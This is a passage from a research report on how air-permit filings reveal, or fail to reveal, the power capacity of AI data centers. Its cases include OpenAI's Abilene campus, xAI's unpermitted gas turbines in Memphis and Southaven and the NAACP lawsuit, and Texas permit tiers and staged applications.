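State law can also exempt a project from review. Urban Milwaukee's *We Energies Will Spend $335 Million on Microsoft Development* reports that the Wisconsin utility's planned $335 million distribution project for Microsoft was exempt from approval by the state's utility commission because the site was on the former Foxconn land. A full review would probably have produced evidence about how much power the site needed.

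West Virginia went further in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise, lighting or other land-use rules to state-certified "high impact" data centers. The bill also exempts certified microgrid districts, where power plants can supply data centers directly. For these projects, the state air permit may be the most detailed public document available before construction starts.

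## How close do permit figures come to a campus's real capacity?

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good test of permit figures because plenty of other evidence about its size is available. Its air permits list the generating equipment accurately, but the usual calculation from backup generators gives at most 136 MW for an eight-building campus that can draw about 1.2 GW. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, by contrast, the cooling capacity in a permit came within 1% of an outside estimate.

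### The equipment on file at Abilene

Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, told the Texas regulator, TCEQ, that the site had passed in June 2025 from Abilene DC 1, LLC to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Both owners' contacts have crusoe.ai email addresses, which points to the developer, Crusoe. The state file isn't under the name of OpenAI or of Oracle, which owns the chips. The safest search term is the site's registration number, RN112029061, which didn't change with the transfer.

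The same file contains a description of the equipment from April 2025. (Solar is the name of a turbine manufacturer. These machines burn gas.)

| Equipment | Number | Output, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 350 turbine | 5 | 38 MW | 190.0 MW |
| GE LM2500 turbine | 5 | 34.1 MW | 170.5 MW |
| **All gas turbines** | **10** | | **360.5 MW** |
| Caterpillar C175 diesel generator | 6 | 3 MW | 18.0 MW |
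| Caterpillar 3516 diesel generator | 9 | 2 MW | 18.0 MW |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel generator | 3 | 2.5 MW | 7.5 MW |
| Caterpillar 3516 diesel generator | 16 | 3 MW | 48.0 MW |
| Baudouin diesel generator | 28 | 2.8 MW | 78.4 MW |
| **All diesel generators** | **62** | | **169.9 MW** |

These totals confirm the figures of 360 and 170 MW in press and research reports. TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for the site lists the same 62 generators and 10 turbines individually, but that list doesn't include their capacity in megawatts. The nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reports that the developers have built all 72 units.

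The permitted emissions are also consistent with the April description, under which the turbines may run all year. The permits allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight. If 360.5 MW of turbines ran at full output all year, that would be about 0.51 tons per MWh, slightly below the 0.56 tons typical of a newer simple-cycle turbine.

The diesel fleet had grown quickly. The first forms, from January 2025, list 46 pieces of equipment and five groups of generators, compared with seven in April. If those five groups were the same size as in April, there were 18 generators, 18 fuel tanks and 10 turbines, which matches the total of 46. Crusoe's diesel capacity would then have grown from 43.5 MW to 169.9 MW in less than three months. The April form still gives the old count of 46, so a reader who relied on that field would miss the change.

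### Other evidence of the campus's size

Epoch AI made six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. Some estimates come from direct reports of power capacity, and others from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips. Eight buildings at 147 MW each total 1,176 MW, and the lowest and highest estimates give a range of 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

Company statements support the chosen figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes Oracle as saying on a September 2026 earnings call that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW or 75% of the capacity, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, which matches the IT power Crusoe had reported earlier. Dividing 147 MW by 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to Epoch AI's default of 1.4 for such sites. All of these figures are design capacities, not meter readings.

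Capacity also arrived in stages. Epoch AI estimates that IT power was 103 MW in September 2025, 412 MW in May 2026 and 824 MW in November 2026. The November figure is less certain than Oracle's 618 MW, because Epoch AI estimated the dates for the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took.

### Why the diesel generators give such a low figure

Business Insider's rule is that maximum demand is 50 to 80% of generator capacity, which gives 85 to 136 MW for the 62 diesel generators. Even 136 MW is less than one building needs and only about an eighth of what the whole campus can draw.

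One possible explanation is that the generators cover only the first buildings. The April description says it covers the "full buildout of the facility", but a site drawing in the same file shows power lines from the turbines to Buildings 1 and 2 only, and Epoch AI describes the application as being for those two buildings. This explains only part of the gap:

| If the generators serve | Facility power | Diesel nameplate as a share of it |
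|---|---|---|
| All eight buildings | 1,176 MW | 14% |
| Buildings 1 and 2 only | 294 MW | 58% |

Even with two buildings, the diesels couldn't supply the full load with every machine running. Some of them may not back up computers, since the drawing also shows black-start generators beside the turbines. The rule fails at Abilene because it assumes the diesel fleet can power the whole data center.

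The turbines may provide the missing backup. Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup power, although the permit allows continuous use. Counting them as backup raises the total to 530 MW, and the rule then gives an estimate of 265 to 424 MW. That would cover two buildings but is still at most 36% of the campus's capacity.

Other evidence makes it doubtful that the turbines were always meant as backup. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a plan to start with gas power generated on site and connect to the grid later for more power. Abilene's first substation can supply 200 MW, which Epoch AI considers enough for Buildings 1 and 2. That roughly matches the buildings' IT power of 206 MW, but with cooling and other loads they could draw 294 MW. If both buildings ran at full load before the 1 GW substation was ready, the turbines would have had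 to supply some of the power. According to Floodlight, a thermal image from March 2026 shows one of the ten turbines running, which is consistent with either testing or regular use.

### What the turbines show about each building

The site drawing makes the turbine capacity much more useful, because it assigns the GE turbines to Building 1 and the Solar turbines to Building 2. Each set can then be compared with the load of one building:

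| Building | Turbine capacity | Estimated facility power | Capacity with one turbine out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 (5 GE) | 170.5 MW | 147 MW | 136.4 MW |
| Building 2 (5 Solar) | 190.0 MW | 147 MW | 152.0 MW |

Building 2 has almost exactly one spare turbine. Building 1 would fall about 11 MW short of its full load with one turbine out of service. We would expect these margins if Crusoe sized the plant for two buildings.

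A researcher who didn't know the load could have estimated it from the drawing. The average ratio of load to generator capacity at the five California sites was 77%:

- 360.5 MW × 0.77 = 278 MW for two buildings
- 278 MW ÷ 2 = 139 MW per building
- 139 MW × 8 = about 1.1 GW for the campus

The result is within 6% of Epoch AI's 1,176 MW. Some of that closeness is luck, because the 77% comes from diesel fleets and may not suit turbines. With no allowance for spares, the result would be 1.4 GW. The two figures also may not be fully independent, since Epoch AI names the turbines among its evidence for Abilene's capacity. Still, this method's rough answer is far better than the one from the diesel generators. The method also requires knowing that there will be eight similar buildings, which has to come from building records, satellite images or the developer.

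The same drawing, dated December 2024, labels positions for six turbines of each kind, while the permit covers five. Counting the positions would give 433 MW, which overstates the permitted capacity.

### The later application

In a later application, the developers asked to add 41 turbines and 18 diesel generators, according to Floodlight. TCEQ's public summary, *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, describes what the permit will cover only as "additional power generation equipment" for the data center buildings. It lists 760 tons of NOx a year but omits the capacity in megawatts and the number of machines.

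There are two ways to estimate the size of this expansion:

- **From the count:** the first ten turbines average 36 MW, so 41 more would come to about 1.5 GW.
- **From the NOx:** at GW Ranch's 0.37 tons per megawatt, 760 tons would correspond to about 2.1 GW.

The turbine count is a better basis for estimating capacity than the NOx total, which also includes the diesel generators and depends on how clean the turbines are. Adding 41 average-sized turbines to the first ten would bring the site to about 1.8 GW, about 1.5 times what the eight buildings can draw.

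A larger planned campus probably explains the excess. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. The existing buildings' 1.2 GW and Microsoft's 900 MW add up to the original 2.1 GW. The new turbines may still be installed for Microsoft's buildings, but crediting them all to OpenAI would overstate its capacity.

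Crusoe's equipment orders had also suggested a larger power plant than the first permit, which covers only five GE turbines. Crusoe ordered 10 GE turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. These orders are weaker evidence about Abilene than a permit application for the site, because an order doesn't fix where a turbine will go.

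A third application covers equipment already on the list. Its summary, also titled *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, describes a request to let the five 34.1 MW GE turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each. The application has its own permit number, so a researcher who added up capacity by permit could count the same 170.5 MW twice.

### A close match at Omaha

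Google's Omaha data center has cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Regulators often ask how much water flows through such towers, because escaping droplets leave fine particles in the air. One permit document lists a flow capacity of 144,480 gallons a minute, according to Epoch AI.

The industry's standard conversion treats 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 15,000 Btu an hour, or 4,396 watts:

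- 144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW of heat

Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW without using the flow. It counted seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each in an aerial image, and applied a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The two figures differ by about 0.6%.

The match is good evidence that the model can measure cooling towers, but weaker evidence about the building's electricity. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, because cooling removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 212 MW of cooling corresponds to 176 to 212 MW of IT power and 212 to 254 MW of facility power. Spare towers would lower both ranges. The conversion also assumes the water cools by 10°F in the tower. If it cooled by 12°F, the same flow would remove 254 MW of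 heat.

Cooling is still a better measure of an AI site's capacity than diesel generators are. An operator can leave part of a data center without backup, but almost all the electricity that the computers use turns into heat that the cooling has to remove. However, many sites have no permit figure for cooling. Abilene, for example, uses air-cooled chillers, which have no cooling-tower flow to report.

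### How far Epoch AI relies on permits

Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources about future plans, and air permits a good source for how much backup power a company intends to install. Its main reservation is that plans go out of date as schedules slip and sites shrink or grow. Satellite images of installed cooling equipment show what a site can support now, but with wide error bars. Abilene is also an example of the low backup capacity that Epoch AI warns about at the largest AI sites.

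Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the error margins from combining satellite images, permits and hardware specifications as "surprisingly narrow". According to the group's later analysis, an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a building estimated at 103 MW, that range is 74 to 144 MW.

That error range applies to all of Epoch AI's IT power estimates, whatever mix of evidence went into them, so it is not the error of a permit-based estimate. The diesel calculation for the Abilene campus was too low by a factor of at least 8.6.

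Epoch AI also gives a narrower range for its cooling model, whose results fall between 77% and 118% of reference values. This test is less demanding than it appears because some of the reference values are estimates, such as IT power calculated from chip counts, and Epoch AI adjusted the model using the reference data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts, though Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

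### Lower and upper bounds

Some permit figures can still set a limit on a site's capacity when they can't give a good estimate of it:

| Permit figure | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Half the diesel nameplate | Lower bound on facility power | Abilene: 85 MW |
| Full diesel nameplate | Upper bound only on the load with diesel backup | Abilene: 170 MW |
| Turbine nameplate, with no other power supply | Upper bound on facility power | GW Ranch: 7.65 GW |
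| Turbine nameplate, with a grid connection | Neither | Abilene: 360 MW, then about 1.8 GW |
| Total cooling capacity | Upper bound on IT power | Omaha building: 212 MW |

Half the combined nameplate capacity of a campus's diesel generators is a cautious lower bound on the campus's capacity, because it allows for a full duplicate set of generators. This estimate can be far too low, as at Abilene, but a finished site is unlikely to have less capacity.

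Turbine capacity limits a campus's total capacity only where turbines are the sole source of power. Abilene's first permit covered less than a third of the campus's eventual capacity, and the later application would bring the turbine total well above that capacity. For a site with a grid connection, substation capacity is a better upper limit on the power the grid can deliver. Abilene's two substations total 1.2 GW, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the eight buildings.

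Every lower bound in the table also holds only if the company installs what it has permission to install. In September 2025, five months after the April filing, Epoch AI could see only five of Abilene's ten turbines in place, with the other five still under construction. The plant didn't look complete until March 2026.

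## When does generating equipment run without a permit on file?

At Abilene the permits came before the equipment, but at two power plants in the Memphis area, SpaceX's AI company, xAI, installed dozens of gas turbines before any regulator had issued an air permit for them. A permit search would have found no on-site generation at either plant, although one had 421 MW of turbines and the other at least 495 MW.

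### Turbines permitted and turbines on site

xAI built its first large data center, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, and put the turbines beside it. Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Most of the turbine counts below come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), with which the civil-rights organization sued xAI over the Southaven plant. A complaint gives one side's case, but for Southaven this one relies on dated photographs and on emails to the state regulator from xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants.

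| Date | Site | Turbines with a permit | Turbines on site | Evidence for the number on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 0 | 16 (105 MW) | NAACP |
| March 31, 2025 | Memphis | 0 | 35 (421.4 MW) | NAACP |
| July 2025 | Memphis | 15 | over 30 before the permit | Press report |
| August 1, 2025 | Southaven | 0 | 3 | Consultant's emails |
| October 31, 2025 | Southaven | 0 | 18, at least 9 of them running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
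| December 18, 2025 | Southaven | 0 | 27 (at least 495 MW) | Consultant and regulator |
| March 10, 2026 | Southaven | 41 permanent (1,200 MW) | 27 temporary | Satellite images |
| Early May 2026 | Southaven | the same 41 | 46 temporary | Regulator's emails |
| June 2026 | Southaven | the same 41 | 57 or 59 temporary | Press and plaintiffs' lawyers |

Shelby County, which contains Memphis, issued the first permit in July 2025, reportedly for 15 turbines. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that more than 30 turbines had powered the site for over a year by then, but the NAACP's dates suggest that the fleet reached that size only in late 2024 or early 2025.

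The NAACP describes the county permit as covering "a different configuration" of turbines, including a model called the SMT-130, with a limit of 87 tons of NOx a year. There are two ways to estimate its capacity:

- **From the count:** 15 turbines × 16.48 MW, the SMT-130's rating in SpaceX's Brownsville filing = 247 MW.
- **From the NOx:** 87 tons ÷ 0.37 tons per MW, the ratio at GW Ranch = 235 MW.

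The two results agree well, so the permit probably describes the plant that xAI intended to keep fairly well. Both are less than 60% of the 421 MW that the NAACP counted at the site in March 2025.

Some of the missing turbines went to Mississippi. xAI moved its smaller, temporary turbines there after applying for the Memphis permits, according to Rozier and Lin (2026) in *State to hold permit hearing for xAI turbines in Southaven*. Adding up the largest fleets seen at each site would therefore count some turbines twice.

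The plan at Southaven kept changing after the first turbines arrived. Trinity Consultants told the regulator to expect 16 turbines in August 2025, 17 and then 18 in September, and 27 in December. Its emails give 400.5 MW for the 18 turbines, while the NAACP gives at least 495 MW for the 27. The two totals must use different ratings, because otherwise the nine added turbines would average only 10.5 MW each, and the smallest model on the site produces 13 MW by the NAACP's own figures. The consultant's total matches ratings of 16.5 MW for each SMT-130, 25 MW for each GE TM2500 and 35 MW for a single machine called an M35. At those ratings the 27 turbines would total 566 MW, 14% more than the NAACP's figure. The NAACP's lower ratings may allow for hot weather.

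### The permit for the replacement plant

On March 10, 2026, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. According to the Mississippi Free Press, they will replace the 27 temporary turbines already on the site. The NAACP notes that the permanent turbines are entirely different makes and models. The draft permit did not mention the temporary turbines or count their emissions, and the NAACP (2026) objected to this in a February letter to the regulator.

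The application seems accurate about the future plant. It lists estimated emissions of over 6 million tons a year, according to Ground News' *NAACP threatens to sue Musk’s xAI over Mississippi gas turbines*. That figure can only refer to greenhouse gases. If the plant ran at 1,200 MW all year, it would emit 0.57 tons per MWh, about right for newer simple-cycle turbines. A researcher who ran this check would have accepted the file without learning about the machines powering the data center at the time.

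The permit's NOx limit would also have been a poor guide to the temporary fleet's capacity. The permit allows 423.39 tons a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP estimates that the 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,700 tons, or 3.4 tons per megawatt, because only the SMT-130s have catalytic NOx controls. Applying the permitted ratio to the 1,700 tons would have given an estimate of 4.8 GW, nearly ten times the real capacity.

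xAI kept adding temporary turbines after it received the permit. It installed 19 between late March and early May 2026, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, a summary of reporting by WIRED. That would make 46. By June there were 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The law group Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, counted 59 that month in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*.

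Neither source gives the capacity of this larger fleet, but it can be estimated by scaling up from the 27 turbines and their 495 MW:

- **From the count:** 57 to 59 turbines at the same average size = about 1.0 to 1.1 GW.
- **From formaldehyde:** 47 tons a year against 19 for the first 27 turbines = about 1.2 GW.
- **From NOx:** 5,000 tons a year against 1,700 = about 1.5 GW.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports the newer emissions figures as allegations, and the scaling assumes they describe the fleet in about June. The NOx result is probably too high, because a fleet with a larger share of uncontrolled turbines emits more per megawatt. By that summer, the temporary turbines may have had about the same capacity as the permitted plant. A researcher who took the permit's 1.2 GW as the site's capacity would then have been roughly right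 by coincidence, but would have had the wrong list of machines.

### Is a turbine on a trailer a mobile source?

On July 25, 2025, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) by email that the company could install and run the turbines without permits. MDEQ agreed four days later, before the first turbine arrived. Its letter, which the NAACP attached to the complaint, said the turbines were exempt because each would stay on a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and would be on the site for less than 12 months.

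The state's air-quality plan exempts some equipment from construction permits, including recreational heaters and "mobile sources". MDEQ and xAI classify the turbines as mobile sources. Governor Tate Reeves repeated that position in a letter supporting xAI, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

The NAACP replies that mobile sources are things such as cars, trains and aircraft, which pollute while they move. It cites a federal emissions standard under which a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. It also argues that the state's plan has no exemption for temporary equipment, so the 12-month condition has no legal basis.

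The turbines' size and installation support the NAACP's description. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs' account in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. At Southaven they stand on concrete pads, with gas and water lines that look permanent, and at least ten transformers sit between the rows. xAI's strongest point is that it asked the regulator first and received a written answer.

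EPA finalized emission standards with a looser category for temporary turbines on January 15, 2026, which added to the dispute. MDEQ argued that the new rule lets each state decide whether such turbines need a permit. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, argued that the rule reduces the burden on temporary turbines but still requires permits for them. When journalists asked EPA which reading was correct, the agency referred them to the state, according to Rozier and Lin.

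The NAACP sued on April 14, 2026. Besides the missing construction permit, it alleges that the plant needed a PSD permit because its potential to emit NOx is far above the 250-ton threshold. It asks the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation.

### The rulings so far

In June, the Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed, citing national security and the government's authority over enforcement. On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join but held that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to dismiss a citizens' lawsuit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

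On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her central holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP" (the state's air-quality plan). She also held that the NAACP has the right to sue and that such lawsuits are constitutional. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that view doesn't bind the court.

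The October 30 ruling rejects the exemption xAI relied on, but it doesn't decide whether the company violated the Act or what penalties, if any, it would face. As of November 22, that ruling was the newest entry on Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

The decision affects which machines appear in the public file. If it stands, trailer-mounted turbines in Mississippi should need a permit before they run. But it interprets only one state's plan, and other states have their own lists of exemptions. SpaceX's Brownsville filing in Texas listed all 35 of its temporary turbines, including SMT-130s and TM2500s like those at Southaven, so the same model can be on file in one state but not in another.

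### How outsiders found the turbines

Neighbors of the Southaven plant have complained of a constant hum since August 2025, the month the first turbines arrived, according to Rozier and Lin. Researchers can use such complaints to decide where and when to look for turbines, but not to count them.

An aerial photograph from October 31 shows 18 turbines, and images from January to April 2026 show at least 27. Thermal cameras pick up hot exhaust, so they can show which turbines are running. A thermal image from the same October flight shows at least nine of the 18 in use, five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. Based on the NAACP's ratings, those nine could produce about 160 MW, a little under half of what all 18 could produce. According to Ground News, a second set of images, taken by Floodlight in late January, shows a dozen running.

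The two thermal counts are lower than the company's account. On December 11 Trinity Consultants told MDEQ that the first 18 turbines were operational, which can mean they were able to run, not that they were all running at once. A thermal image captures only a moment, and some turbines may have been spares or under repair. It also can't show how much power each turbine was generating. So the count of hot stacks gives a minimum number of working turbines but doesn't measure the data center's load.

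The regulator had a record of the turbines in its correspondence but not among its permits. Its emails give the most detail, including the models, the pollution controls and the date each of the first 18 turbines arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center obtained the 2026 emails about the 19 added turbines through a public records request and shared them with WIRED, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

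xAI later supplied evidence of how much the turbines mattered. In August 2026, opposing a request to shut them down, it told the court that without power from the plant its chatbot Grok would "largely cease to function", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). The company had a reason to stress the harm of a shutdown, but the statement rules out the possibility that the turbines were idle or only for emergencies.

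### Vineland, New Jersey

Unlike the Southaven dispute, the second case does not involve an unusual state exemption. DataOne is building a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, to supply AI computing to Microsoft through the Dutch company Nebius. In August 2026, Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* reported that a thermal drone had filmed at least 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running. None had a permit. Maintenance logs suggest that the first generators started in October 2025, and earlier drone footage appears to show 25 running in late June 2026.

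The state's file would have misled a researcher about the equipment on the site. DataOne had applied for an air permit for more than 30 large gas engines, which it later gave up in favor of fuel cells. New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection found several deficiencies in the application, and DataOne withdrew it in May. The application described only the abandoned engines and did not mention the 62 smaller generators on the site.

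A department spokesperson told Floodlight that the agency had not permitted any generators there and had no applications for them under review. Inspectors had noticed the machines on July 29, but the agency was still deciding whether the site complied with the law. DataOne didn't answer questions about the generators, saying only that it "remains committed to meeting all applicable environmental and permitting requirements". The EPA said that permitting was New Jersey's responsibility.

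Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that DataOne needed a final permit before bringing the generators to the site and that its conduct violated federal law. Neither a court nor the state had ruled on his claim when the article appeared.

The number of generators here is a poor guide to their capacity. The gas generators at the San José project are 0.45 MW each, while VoltaGrid's in Covington average 2.7 MW. At those sizes, the 45 running units could produce from 20 to 123 MW, and all 62 from 28 to 169 MW. The equipment list in a permit application would have shown their capacity. Without one, a researcher needs the supplier's records or photographs sharp enough to identify the model.

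As at Southaven, the next air permit will probably describe the permanent equipment, here the fuel cells, rather than the machines that powered the first computers. The city of Vineland had already issued a stop-work order over the fuel cells because DataOne moved them to the site without permission.

### How to treat a missing permit

The absence of a permit is weak evidence that a site has no generating equipment. At Southaven, a permit search would have found nothing for more than seven months after the first turbines arrived. The absence is still some evidence, because most developers do apply, and companies have less reason to rush the installation of backup diesel generators. The risk of overlooking equipment is greatest when a developer wants to open an AI campus before its grid connection or permanent power plant is ready, because rented or trailer-mounted generators are most useful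 then.

Nobody knows how common it is for data centers to run generating equipment without a permit on file. Floodlight has found unpermitted equipment at data centers in two states, but it has flown over only some sites, chosen because there was already a story to follow. Cleanview counts nearly 60 data centers that plan their own gas plants, so it could happen at many sites.

If a data center is running more chips on a given date than its grid connection and permitted generators could power at the time, there is probably another source of power on or near the site. Recent satellite images can then show whether there are rows of trailers and exhaust stacks. A researcher can also ask the regulator for exemption letters and correspondence about the address, not just permits. MDEQ sent its letter to xAI three days before the first turbines reached Southaven, so a request for it could have revealed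 the plant more than seven months before the permit did.

A permit may cover equipment that will replace units already running, so adding the two capacities would overstate the total. SpaceX's two phases at Brownsville are an example. The permit's date also doesn't reliably show when generation began. Colossus 2 was using power from the site months before March 2026, and approval alone doesn't put the 41 new turbines into service.

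## How early do permits appear, and do they show the whole project?

An air-permit application for a data center can become public anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year before the generators arrive, depending mainly on the type of permit. Many applications cover only one building, one phase or one company's share of the equipment, so even an early filing may describe only a small part of the eventual site.

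### When the application enters the record

Where an agency takes public comment, the usual order is application, review, draft permit, comment period, final permit, installation and operation. Outsiders may first hear of the project at the draft stage, because some agencies' online lists, such as Virginia's, leave out pending applications.

A developer needs the permit before installing the equipment, so the latest filing date is the installation date minus the length of the agency's review. For a major source, the review often takes a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026). Some Texas permits take only weeks. Suppose a developer wants to install generators 12 months after breaking ground:

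| What the developer may build before the permit | Length of review | Latest filing date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing permanent | 12 months | 12 months before ground-breaking |
| The building, but not the generators | 12 months | At ground-breaking |
| The building, but not the generators | 3 weeks | About 11 months after ground-breaking |

The same project could therefore enter the record at dates nearly two years apart. Developers can file earlier than they have to, as several did in Virginia to beat the July 2026 deadline. The record came late at Abilene, where construction began in the summer of 2024 but the site drawing in the air-permit file dates from December.

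### The Texas tiers

Texas has three main tiers of air permit for data-center power equipment. A developer who qualifies for either of the lower two can get approval without public notice.

| Permit | Typical equipment | Notice of the individual project | Right to request a hearing | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Emergency diesel generators | None | None | Very short |
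| Standard permit | Gas turbines or engines below the major-source threshold | None | None | Weeks |
| PSD permit | Large gas plants | Yes | Yes, for people the plant would affect | About six months for Project Matador |

In Texas, a site that meets the preset conditions of a permit by rule can claim the permit, or register for it with the state regulator, TCEQ, without a full individual review. The rule for emergency engines can cover diesel fleets of more than 150 MW, according to the University of Houston Law Center. If a site only claims the permit, researchers may have no filing to find.

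A standard permit also has preset conditions, but the developer registers each plant with TCEQ. The public could comment when the agency adopted the standard permit for power generation in 2007, but gets no notice of individual registrations. A version for gas engines took effect in January 2025. State rules bar new major sources from using a standard permit, so it mattered that SpaceX's emissions cap at Brownsville was just below the major-source threshold. TCEQ issued SpaceX's permit about ten weeks after the company filed, even with the governor's pause on data-center permits.

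A PSD permit requires a full review, with public notice and a comment period. Project Matador's permit took from August 2025 to February 2026. Applicants can speed up the review by paying a surcharge, which funds overtime and outside reviewers.

The University of Houston Law Center also cites a much faster case, a 519 MW gas-engine plant that reportedly got its permit three weeks after applying. The Center presents this as a quick PSD review, which is doubtful because federal rules require a 30-day comment period for PSD permits. Three weeks would be possible only if the count began partway through the process.

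A standard permit would fit better. The plant's size and type match Misae Gas Power's project near San Antonio. At GW Ranch's rate of 0.37 tons of NOx per megawatt, 519 MW of engines would emit about 192 tons a year, below the 250-ton threshold. If the three-week figure is right, a plant large enough to power three of Abilene's buildings could go from application to approval between two monthly searches of the state's files.

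Hearing requests have added little to the record of the largest plants. A contested case hearing, which works somewhat like a trial, could produce testimony about a plant's design and customers. TCEQ's commissioners refused one for Matador, against the recommendation of the agency's public-interest lawyers. In October 2025 they took 45 seconds, by opponents' timing, to refuse one for the 1.2 GW Sandow Lakes plant.

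### Floodlight's count of Texas minor permits

At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for on-site power equipment since 2024, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. The permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, which together may emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year.

That is about 55 generators per site and 1.2 tons per generator, almost exactly the averages in Virginia. At Virginia's average size of 2.5 MW, the Texas generators would total about 5.3 GW. The Texas fleets therefore look ordinary for data centers, but the public got unusually little notice of them.

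More than half of the 38 sites had estimated NOx emissions just under a threshold that would have required public input and a more detailed review. CyrusOne estimated 249.1 tons a year for hundreds of generators in the town of Whitney, where the threshold was 250 tons, according to Floodlight. Vantage got permission for 99.8 tons at a site outside San Antonio, where the threshold was 100. Most of the others must also have been near the 100-ton threshold or a lower one, because 20 sites at 249 tons each would emit about 5,000 tons, twice the total for all 38.

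Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief, told Floodlight that Texas designed the permit by rule for an operator with one to three backup generators, not 62 as at Abilene. TCEQ didn't answer Floodlight's specific questions, but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation.

A data center can meet every condition of a permit by rule with a generator fleet far larger than regulators had in mind when they wrote the rule. It is also normal for a synthetic minor source to stay just below a threshold. But this means that outsiders are least likely to hear in advance about the sites with the strongest reason to limit their permitted emissions.

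### Why an application may cover only part of a site

Developers often build a campus in phases and apply for each phase separately. Google applied for an air permit for Project Skye in Chesterfield County, Virginia, on June 30, 2026, one day before the state's stricter engine standard took effect. The application covers one building and 21 diesel generators, but the campus could eventually have four buildings, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Generators for the other three would have to meet the new standard.

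At the Virginia average of 2.5 MW per generator, the 21 generators would total about 53 MW. If the other buildings had the same generators, the campus would have 84 of them, totaling about 210 MW. A reader who assumed the first application covered the whole project would underestimate its generator capacity by a factor of four. Checking the number of buildings in the county's planning file is a simple way to spot this kind of gap.

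The emissions thresholds can also reward a developer for applying in steps. If a site is already a minor source, an expansion counts as minor as long as the added emissions alone stay below the major-source threshold, as EPA explains in its July 2026 proposal. Suppose a site has a limit of 240 tons of NOx and the PSD line is 250:

- **One application:** 480 tons for the full site, which needs a PSD permit.
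- **Two applications:** 240 tons at first and another 240 tons later, neither of which needs one.

After the second step the site is a major source, and much smaller increases will then trigger a PSD review.

This is legal only if the two steps are separate projects. EPA's aggregation policies require agencies to evaluate a project as a whole, and its handbooks use the term "sham permits" for minor permits that precede a major one, according to Floodlight. Buckheit said the staged permits at Abilene could violate those policies. Floodlight found the same pattern of small permits followed by large expansions at several Texas sites. Vantage first got minor permits for 22 diesel generators in San Antonio and now wants more than 80, so the first permits covered about a quarter of the planned fleet.

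A developer can have innocent reasons for applying in stages. It may not have a customer or a final design for the later buildings, and a permit can expire before their construction begins. The test is whether the developer had already planned the expansion when it filed the first application. Air permits alone seldom show this. Land purchases, site plans, tax-abatement agreements and dated equipment orders are better evidence.

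### Covington's two minor permits

In Covington, Georgia, Serverfarm's 37 diesel generators and VoltaGrid's 33 gas generators next door are in separate applications for minor permits.

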